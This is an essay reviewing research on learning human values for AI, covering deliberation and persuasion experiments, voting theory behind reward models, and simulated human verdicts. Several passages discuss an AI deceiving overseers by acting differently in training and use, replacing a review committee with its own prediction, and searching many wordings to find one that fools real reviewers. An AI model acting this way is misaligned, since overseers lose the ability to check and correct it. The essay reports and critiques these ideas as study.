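A group can agree on a mistake, so more agreement isn't necessarily better judgement. Tessler and colleagues asked 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to discuss the same nine questions in separate groups, and checked whether opinions moved in the same direction across groups. They tended to on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

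The researchers found no sign that slanted AI statements had caused these shifts, although with 200 people they could have missed a modest effect. In all five shifts, participants moved towards agreeing with the survey statement as worded. Asking some participants about the opposite statement would have shown whether they had changed their minds about prisons or had just become more inclined to agree with survey statements.

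The experiment gives no evidence about knowledge, because it left out the briefings and expert testimony of a normal citizens' assembly, and the machine can't check facts. It also gives no evidence about stability, because participants rated their positions only just before and just after each session. A developer could learn from the final statements what a group will accept after an hour, but not whether its members would still accept it a week later.

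There is also a philosophical objection to building a machine that aims for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that seeking agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't explain why members' own positions should move closer together.

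Research since then has left most of these gaps open. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that few studies have tested how well AI tools for deliberation work. The review *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups may be much less willing to take part if an AI mediates. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save time but wouldn't improve anyone's judgement.

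### How far AI can shift people's views

Experiments on persuasion show that a conversation with an AI can easily change people's answers to moral questions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that argued from consequences. 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then gave their own answer. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

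Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles. Right after the discussions, people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules than people who had used the consequence-based one. The consequence-based chatbot's users scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on weighing consequences. A difference of 0.90 typically means that about 82% of the higher-scoring group scores above the other group's average. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

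The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the later test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may simply have remembered their earlier decisions.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests the effect could spread to other questions. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more inclined to follow rules, and this inclination was associated with less support for policies the chatbot hadn't discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal abortion. This evidence comes from a statistical model of how moral inclinations affect policy views, so it is weaker than a direct difference in support between the groups would be. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such effect on policy views.

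These experiments are a serious warning for the judgement-first route. Participants considered each dilemma, discussed it and then answered for themselves, much as a developer might ask raters to do. If the dilemmas have right answers, the two chatbots can't both have moved people towards them. Yet a developer who saw only one group could easily have mistaken the change for better judgement.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) gives a similar result for two versions of the trolley problem. After reading AI arguments against their answer, 32% of participants changed their mind about diverting a runaway trolley and 37% about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong simply asked people about such dilemmas again a week later, only 14% of the answers changed sides. The studies differ in other ways, but the gap suggests the arguments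 had some effect beyond ordinary inconsistency.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 British political issues with 76,977 people. A conversation with one of the stronger models typically moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Models were more persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence than when instructed to appeal to people's moral values or tell stories. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

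In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI systems with people, including champion debaters. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

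Most of this influence faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after a median of ten months, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. So a single conversation may have little lasting effect on what somebody values. But a developer who collects ratings right after the conversation would record the full effect, and a model trained on those ratings would still reflect it ten months later.

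People also couldn't tell good information from bad. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. When a conversation contained more false claims, people were hardly more suspicious that their partner had lied. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. This makes it risky to judge an assistant by asking people whether it helped them understand the issue.

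People's actions may change separately from their stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not those that changed behaviour most. A developer who checks only an assistant's influence on opinions could therefore miss its influence on choices, or the reverse.

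### Telling improvement from persuasion

One way to test whether assistance improves people's judgement is to give similar groups assistants that argue for opposite sides. Suppose half of the public thinks younger patients should have priority for kidneys. Support rises to 68% in the group whose assistant argues for this and falls to 48% in the group whose assistant argues against it. The average is 58%, so the two groups share a rise of 8 points, and the side the assistant took moved support another 10 points up or down. Those 10 points shouldn't count as improvement.

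The 8 points could come from facts that both assistants mentioned, or from people thinking about the question properly for the first time. They could also come from a bias that both assistants share, which is more likely if the same company built them. A third group should answer twice without any assistant, since some people change their answers anyway.

Hearing only one side would sway most people, even careful ones, so this test is rather harsh. A fairer version would have everyone talk to both assistants, half in each order, which would also show whether the order of the arguments mattered.

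Another test is to ask factual questions before and after the assistance, as deliberative polls do. It is a better sign if people support a policy more because they have learned how long a transplanted kidney lasts than if they support it more without learning anything. A developer could also put a known factual error into some of the assistant's arguments and see whether people are still persuaded. The persuasion experiments suggest that many would be.

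A change that disappears within a week is a poor basis for learning someone's values, but persistence alone isn't enough. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the two groups moved in opposite directions, and both changes lasted at least two weeks.

None of these experiments tested whether assistance or deliberation makes people less sensitive to framing, although that is one of the main faults the judgement-first route is meant to correct. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem would be an easy way to find out. Researchers could give one group the version about lives saved and another the version about deaths, let both deliberate with an assistant, and see whether the 50-point gap between the groups shrinks. If it did, people's answers would depend less on the wording, although the assistant could still have talked both groups into the same programme. Repeating the experiment with an assistant that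 favoured the other programme would help rule that out.

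## How to learn from people who disagree

People may still disagree after their judgement improves. In one set of Tessler and colleagues' experiments, most groups were still divided after using the AI mediator. A developer who trains one chatbot for all of these people still has to combine their answers, even if they all thought carefully.

Suppose a user has found out that a friend's partner is cheating, and asks a chatbot what to do. It could give one of three replies:

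- A: tell the friend now.
- B: give the partner a week to confess first.
- C: stay out of it.

Of 100 raters, 60 rank the replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Every rater is consistent, and A beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. Yet a reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs gives B the highest score. B loses to A but beats C by 100 to 0, so it wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and C wins 20%.

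### How a reward model counts votes

Ranking options by their average win rate is equivalent to using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Here B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Dividing these totals by 200, the most any option could get, gives the average win rates.

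Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, provided that it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Developers don't have to choose this rule, because it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until, for every answer y,

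observed average win rate of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The right-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They predict that B beats A 58 times in 100, but A beats B 60 times in 100. More data wouldn't correct this, because no three scores fit all three votes.

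Training the chatbot then magnifies the small gap between B and A. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot starts equally likely to give either reply and β is 10, it ends up giving B about 95% of the time.

Technical choices that look minor can change the winner. Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to the survey, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

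The choice of replies to compare also matters, since B is ahead only because it does so well against C. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled replies, A would come first without anyone changing their mind. A would also win, with 120 points to B's 119, if 21 of the 60 pretended to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

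Nobody ranks B last, and many people would choose it as a fair compromise. But in this case training selected it without anybody deciding that broad acceptability should count for more than a majority.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Now suppose three groups of equal size rank the replies differently: the first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The third group would rather stay out of it, but thinks that anyone who gets involved should be honest with the friend at once. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

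Each person is consistent, but the majority's preferences run in a circle, which no single scale can represent. A reward model gives all three replies the same score and predicts even splits. In practice, chance would leave one slightly ahead. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that training would then favour this reply even though it isn't better.

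The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not specific to one voting rule. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
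- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs, since the order of A and B depends on C.

A reward model trained on many people's rankings produces a collective ranking, so the theorem applies to it. Developers who want such a ranking in every case have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Every rule fails for some sets of rankings, but a rule can still combine people's values in other cases. For example, if raters only disagree about how blunt a reply should be, and each prefers replies closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no circles.

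The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings. A rule that uses how strongly people feel can avoid the problem, if that strength can be compared between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons aren't always enough even to rank options by their average scores. Asking each person more than one question helps. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about their structure.

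Finally, a chatbot could give different replies to different people, or sometimes one reply and sometimes another, instead of turning everyone's values into one ranking.

### Keeping a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts that A beats B with probability

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

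where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread warns developers that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge that answer.

Suppose each rater in the 60–40 example gives 2 points to their favourite reply, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. A's scores average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, while B's average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49. A cautious system could compare the lowest score each reply received, 0 for A and 1 for B, and recommend B.

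In the original experiment, some raters judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A cautious model that used the low end of the distribution did so 13% of the time, but was 2 points less accurate about helpfulness. Without this caution, the same model scored the harmful response higher 32% of the time, so learning the distribution did not help by itself.

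This method also loses some information because it treats the scores of different answers as independent. It can show that people disagree about A, but not that the people who rank A last also rank B first.

### Keeping several points of view

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep each point of view together by training a small set of reward models, each with a weight. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one answer should match the share of people who prefer it. The method tries to minimise

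the average of (share of models preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

over many pairs. In the example, a model that ranks the replies A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 match all three votes exactly. No other mixture does.

Usually, though, many mixtures fit. If every comparison splits 50–50, half of the raters could rank the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, making B everyone's second choice. Or half could rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, making C everyone's second choice. A developer can't tell from anonymous votes which is true, and so shouldn't assume that the models correspond to real groups of people.

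The set can be fairly small. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 people chosen at random, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the votes better than any single model could by only picking a winner for each pair. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary reward model also predicts how the votes split.

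The developer still has to decide how to use the set. The chatbot could present several views or let the user pick one. It could also sample a model for each request, and so recommend A 60% of the time and B 40%. Sampling makes sense for stories, where variety is welcome. But a user who asked twice about the cheating partner might hear "tell your friend now" on Monday and "wait a week" on Thursday, even though every rater was consistent.

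### Looking for a reply that no rival beats

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward model's ranking with a voting rule called a maximal lottery. A lottery gives each answer a probability, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery would beat on average in a vote. If one answer beats every rival head to head, it gets a probability of 1. In the 60–40 example, the chatbot would always recommend A. In the three-group circle, it would give each reply a third of the time.

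A chatbot has too many possible answers for anyone to list, so developers can approximate the lottery with a method called Nash learning from human feedback. Versions of a language model compete to produce answers that people would prefer, and training looks for the model with the best result against its strongest rival:

choose π to maximise the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This needs predictions of which answer people would prefer, but it never has to put all the answers on one scale.

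*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how badly different methods can do. For each method, it finds the worst-case ratio of the best possible average score to the average score the method achieves. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the answer they score higher. For large η, the worst-case ratio is about η/2 for Nash learning, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can do better. For ordinary reward learning, it is at least about η. If η is 20, Nash learning might achieve only a tenth of the best possible average, and reward learning a twentieth or less.

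The result favours Nash learning, but neither guarantee is reassuring. If the 60 only slightly preferred A and the 40 thought A would be a disaster, the lottery would still choose A every time.

### Protecting the people who lose most

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set a minimum benefit for each person, then look for the highest average benefit that keeps everyone at or above that minimum. This requires estimating each person's preferences separately and comparing benefits between people. They show that the minimum works like giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

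Suppose the 60 people value A at 4 points, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40 value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest average, 2.4, but gives the 40 nothing. If everyone must get at least 1 point on average, the chatbot can recommend A only half the time and must recommend B the rest, which lowers the overall average to 1.9. This minimum has the same effect as counting each of the 40 people 2.25 times.

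A developer who raises the minimum as far as possible ends up with the max-min rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as it can be. If everyone uses the simpler 2, 1, 0 scoring, the chatbot recommends A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, and both groups average 1.33 points. The result would be the same if the smaller group had one member instead of 40, which is hard to defend for such an ordinary choice.

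Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how different ways of combining preferences would affect 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Maximising the average benefit, training on everyone's pooled answers, and using a rule equivalent to following a randomly chosen person each left some people worse off than choosing between two responses at random. Requiring that no one be worse off than with a random choice prevented this but lowered the average benefit, mainly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with most others'. These benefits come from a model with 15 features for each response, so they don't show how satisfied people would be after using the chatbots.

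### Near-copies of the same answer

Language models often produce many versions of one answer, which can change the result. If the candidates include four versions of "tell the friend now", C's share of the candidates falls from one third to one sixth, and A overtakes B.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and propose giving similar answers less weight. Each answer's weight depends on how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of A together then get roughly the weight of one answer, and B comes first again. In a small experiment with AI raters, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

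The method keeps accidental repetition from determining whether A or B wins, but it doesn't show which one should. Somebody still has to choose how to measure similarity. "Tell your friend tonight" and "tell your friend after the exams" have similar wording, but the difference could matter a lot to the friend.

### Training directly on mixed preferences

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it also follows the Borda count.

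In their example, users fall into three equally large groups. One loves long summaries, one loves short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. The first two groups score their favourite length 4, medium 1 and the opposite length 0. The third group scores medium 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so direct training favours them.

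Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party would score the five answers. "Not too likely" came first under the Borda count, although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average score. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed the Borda winner. The example is somewhat artificial, since nobody has to choose one answer for the whole country.

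One partial remedy is to collect two comparisons from each rater, estimate how much preferences vary between people, and correct the training for that variation. A developer who has answers from every group on every comparison can do better by using only the cases where the groups agree. Suppose one group prefers A to B by 2 points and an equally large group prefers B to A by 1. Because people's choices are noisy, both groups pick A about 23.7% of the time and both pick B about 8.7% of the time. The ratio is about 2.72, or exp(1), which matches A's total lead of 1 point.

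But the groups disagree in the other 68% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use those cases and still reliably find the best policy. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train separate reward models, which costs more.

### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

The rules give different results for the same 100 raters. Those marked with an asterisk assume the 2, 1, 0 scoring.

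| Rule | Reply to the user |
|---|---|
| Reward model, evenly sampled pairs | B |
| Reward model, majority vote on each pair | A |
| Low end of each reply's scores* | B |
| Highest average score* | B |
| Calibrated set of models, sampled by weight | A 60%, B 40% |
| Maximal lottery | A |
| Max-min* | A one-third, B two-thirds |

None of these differences comes from an error in the data. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* notes that RLHF resolves disagreement only implicitly and rarely uses established voting methods. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a collective decision rule. A developer who uses the default method is therefore making a moral choice, perhaps unknowingly.

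Some people think a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows which rule is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains the argument. If the AI system and every person follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt its assumptions in the paper. People may have no complete ranking of their options, let alone one that can be compared with other people's. Harsanyi also argues for equal weights by considering what someone would choose if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone, but that argument is itself a view about fairness.

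Letting people vote on the rule would not solve the problem, because the developer would still need a rule for counting those votes. It is more practical to test several rules and look for results they share. In the example, none of the rules selects C, so a developer can exclude it without deciding whether to favour the majority's choice or a compromise.

However, even when every rater prefers the same one of two answers, a trained reward model can rank them the other way, according to a proof described in Halpern and colleagues' survey. This can happen when the model scores answers by a weighted sum of their features, because the same weights have to fit the other comparisons too. The proof shows only that such cases exist, but checking for them takes little effort.

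### Whether compromise makes answers bland

A compromise may also be something nobody values. The medium summary is a fair example, since two-thirds of the users much prefer another length. Halpern and colleagues' survey reports a classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Choosing by the low end of a range of scores has a similar effect.

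This matters less when people have to share one decision. A town with one library may settle on opening hours that are nobody's ideal but that residents can reasonably accept. Also, 40 people think the reply about waiting a week is the best advice, so it isn't bland.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that raters who choose different answers may consider several answers acceptable. For example, 55 of the 60 raters who prefer A might also accept B. A developer could ask raters which answers are acceptable as well as which is best, then choose a compromise that people support.

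Users don't need to compromise on the length of summaries, because the chatbot can ask each of them which length they want. Personalisation is less suitable in the case of the cheating partner, since the advice also affects the partner and the friend. Personalised advice could also reinforce what users already think. A developer can make answers less bland by using cautious rules only where a bad answer could do serious harm, much as Steiner recommends caution where models of one person conflict.

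### When some of the views are unjust

A fair voting rule can still produce an unjust result if the voters are prejudiced. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some forms of discrimination, a system trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more say to the people most affected by that harm, partly because they often know more about it.

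A max-min rule, which protects whoever is most upset, doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose 70 raters see nothing wrong with a joke about an ethnic minority, and the other 30, who belong to that minority, find it degrading. A majority rule would keep the joke, while max-min would remove it. But max-min would also remove a story about a mixed-race couple if 30 raters were just as upset by it. If the two cases have identical scores, no rule that uses only the scores can treat them differently.

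Removing extreme views has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues show in their work on calibrated sets that a developer can drop models that disagree unusually often with the population while limiting the loss of accuracy. This would exclude some fanatics, but where prejudice is common it could also exclude the few people who object to it.

*Position* (2026) therefore argues for a moral minimum that no preference can override, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have. This is a reasonable way to treat the two cases differently, but someone has to decide what the minimum is. A minimum chosen by vote may contain the same prejudice, and one chosen by the developer gives a few people a great deal of power over everyone else.

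### Agreeing on standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target. They point out that raters usually answer narrower questions, such as whether a response is helpful or harmful, so their answers are evidence about a standard, not a record of what they want for themselves. On this view, the people an AI system affects should negotiate the standards it follows. Those standards should suit the system's role, so a self-driving car and a personal assistant would have different ones.

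One of their examples shows the difference. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most might say yes. The developers would then know what users would enjoy, but not whether the chatbot should write the stories. Copyright holders could reasonably object, so under the standard they might have a veto even though they are a small minority.

For a personal assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest standards such as admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, recognising that some choices are hard, and respecting other people's interests. An assistant that followed these standards might ask how sure the user is about the affair, explain what each option could mean for the friend, and leave the choice between A, B and C to the user. Many of the 60 and the 40 could accept this reply without agreeing about the affair.

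The proposal wouldn't satisfy everyone. Some users want a recommendation, and an assistant that never gives one would be bland in its own way. Raters would also disagree about whether the reply was helpful, because people can use the same word for different things, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. The proposal usefully narrows the disagreement, but a developer would still need a rule for combining the raters' judgements.

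It also depends on people reaching agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can agree on standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome, which seems right. If a system has little effect on outsiders, groups that can't agree could each run their own. If it could seriously harm others, the researchers hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

They also suggest that AI systems could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, even if no negotiation takes place. This would save a lot of time, but the people affected would have no chance to refuse.

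## Whether a predicted human verdict can replace a real one

An AI system that follows norms people would have agreed to is acting on a prediction. Steiner suggested that an AI could also predict other kinds of human input, such as a review committee's verdict, so that the committee never has to meet. Steiner argued that a committee is a physical system, which can be written as a function, Committee(time, proposal), so an AI that predicts physical systems well could work out the verdict before each important decision.

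Steiner also thought that a committee that physically meets would be easier to manipulate than a prediction made inside the AI's own decision-making. Somebody can bribe or mislead the committee's members, and the AI whose proposal they are reviewing may also be able to sway them.

Bridgers replied that people have to check the AI's values and predictions, and keep checking them, partly because the system may drift. A system that can tell training from real use may behave differently in each, and could deceive people even if it predicted their values perfectly. Bridgers also objected to AI paternalism, but conceded that people could contribute less once checks had shown the AI to be accurate, and that overriding people might sometimes be appropriate for safety.

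Steiner's argument combines three claims that need different kinds of support. Suppose a hospital's AI proposes that patients who miss two appointments should lose their place in the queue, and predicts that a committee of nine patients and staff would approve this by six votes to three. The first claim is that the prediction is correct, which experiments can test. The second is that the AI should aim at the committee's verdict, which depends on whether these nine people would judge well. The third is that the hospital may act on the prediction without holding the vote, which depends on whether it has the authority to do so. The AI could predict the vote correctly even if the committee would have been hasty or the patients are entitled to a real vote.

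### Predicting what individual people will say

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known attempt to simulate real individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

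The second round matters because people don't fully agree with themselves. The researchers originally reported a normalised score:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matches / share of answers the person repeats.

If a simulation matches 68 of someone's 100 answers and the person repeats 80 of them when asked again, the simulation scores 85% (68/80). *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the average in the original study was also 85%, compared with about 70% for simulations given only people's demographics.

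Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8% of people's answers, while people repeated 79.5% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised score of about 92%. Most of that score requires no knowledge of the individual, because giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of the answers, for a normalised score of about 75%.

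A simulation can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% will repeat their earlier answer only 58% of the time. A simulation that always gives their usual answer will be right 70% of the time, so its normalised score is about 121% (70/58). Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that a simulation matched a person's knowledge of themselves.

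Still, the interviews helped. Simulations given only demographics matched 60.4% of answers, hardly more than always giving the most common answer does. Those given only the interview matched 69.4%, and randomly deleting four-fifths of each transcript lowered this only to 67.1%. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

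The same simulations did worse when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations chose what would earn the most money more often than real people did. This is discouraging for value learning, since these games show what people will give up for others, and hours of information about each person didn't help to predict it.

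*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports weaker results for "digital twins", simulations of particular people built from detailed data about them. Their average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations built only from demographics. Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues. The twins tracked differences between people somewhat better than the demographic simulations did, but the correlation was modest.

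One possible reason for the difference is that the twins had to predict answers on subjects further from the data used to build them. Predicting a committee's verdict on an unfamiliar proposal from an AI is closer to this harder task than to predicting answers to an ordinary survey. Both projects also predicted individuals' separate answers, so they didn't test whether a model can predict what a group decides after one member raises a problem nobody else had noticed.

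### How simulated groups lose minority views

Suppose 80 of 100 patients support the hospital's appointment rule and 20 oppose it, but the AI has no information that shows which patients oppose it. If it makes its best guess for each patient, it will predict that all 100 support the rule, and it will be right about 80 of them. It could instead predict each patient's vote at random, with an 80% chance of support. The predicted total would then be about right, but on average the AI would be right about only 68 of the patients. A developer who picks the simulation with the highest individual accuracy may therefore pick one that leaves out the opponents.

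Simulated people do give less varied answers than real people. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of answers among simulations given only demographics was 70% of the real spread. Interviews and survey answers raised it to 87%. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) calls the problem "consensus collapse" and reports that the best model trained on survey data kept only half the spread of human answers. A newer method in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) recovers more of the spread, though the clearest illustration covers only two questions, about competition and satisfaction with the political system.

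Researchers disagree about how simulations misrepresent social groups. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found that models tend to express the same viewpoint whichever demographic group they simulate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for questions linked to identity. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people but 60% to 69% among simulated people, so the models greatly overstated how well politics predicts those attitudes.

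Either mistake would hurt someone with an unusual combination of views, such as a conservative nurse who opposes the appointment rule because of how it would affect poor patients. A simulation might attribute the majority's opinion to this nurse, or a typical conservative's.

Minority views matter especially on a review committee, because it exists partly to find problems others have missed. If a fifth of patients oppose the rule, a randomly chosen committee of nine patients will include at least one opponent about 87% of the time. That person might point out that the only bus to the hospital is often cancelled. A predicted vote of nine to nil would give the hospital no reason to look for such a problem.

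One option is to ask the AI what share of patients would object and why, without having it play each patient. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe the range of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. This would help prepare for a committee meeting, though the AI might still miss an objection that a real patient would raise.

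### Whether the committee's verdict is the right target

Better models may fix many of these errors, but even a perfect prediction would reproduce the committee's faults. If its members would approve the rule on Monday and reject it on Friday, an AI that predicts both votes correctly only reproduces the inconsistency. Steiner's function can represent such a change because time is one of its inputs.

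The AI would have to combine the predictions somehow. A real committee can't forget its first discussion and start again, but an AI could predict the outcomes of 1,000 separate meetings with different wordings, days and orders of argument. If 970 of them approved the rule, the result wouldn't depend much on these details, but if only 520 did, the AI could choose not to act on the approval. This is a good use of prediction for robust learning, although somebody would still have to choose which variations to include and how to weigh different people's votes.

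Supporters of the judgement-first route could also use prediction. An AI might predict what the committee would say after studying hospital queues for a year and hearing from every patient. That could be a better target than a hurried vote, but nobody can check the prediction because the committee will never actually do this. The predicted verdict also depends on the choice of materials and discussions, as any idealised verdict does.

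Steiner's worry about manipulation applies to predicted committees too. A real committee usually sees one version of a proposal, but an AI can privately test thousands of versions on a predicted committee and choose one that would have fooled the real members. Suppose each wording of a harmful proposal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being approved by mistake, and these chances are independent. An AI that tries 5,000 wordings has a better than 99% chance of finding one that is approved. Developers could have a separate system write a neutral summary for the predicted committee, but they would then have to check that system.

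### Testing values learned from unreliable people

Bridgers's question about checking is especially difficult for the robust-learning route. If people's answers are too unreliable to teach an AI their values, they also seem too unreliable to test what it has learned, since either the AI or the people could be wrong when they disagree.

But testing an AI with unreliable raters is easier than teaching it with them. If raters answer yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, an AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 70% of questions (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). One that is right 70% of the time will agree on 60%. A few hundred questions will usually show which AI is better, even though neither the raters nor the AI systems are reliable.

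If raters are wrong 25% of the time, a perfect AI would agree with them only 75% of the time. But if they keep making the same mistakes, an AI that copies them could agree 100% of the time and look much better. Testing an AI on ordinary rater answers held out of training can therefore expose a bad predictor, but it can't show that the AI has learned anything better than the raters' usual opinions.

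More careful verdicts would make a better test. Developers could ask fewer people to deliberate on several hundred cases and keep the results out of training. Careful judgements are too expensive to collect by the million but affordable for a test, so the judgement-first route could help the robust-learning route here. An AI that matched all 300 verdicts in such a test would probably have an error rate below 1% on similar cases. But a 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and the rate could be much higher on new kinds of cases.

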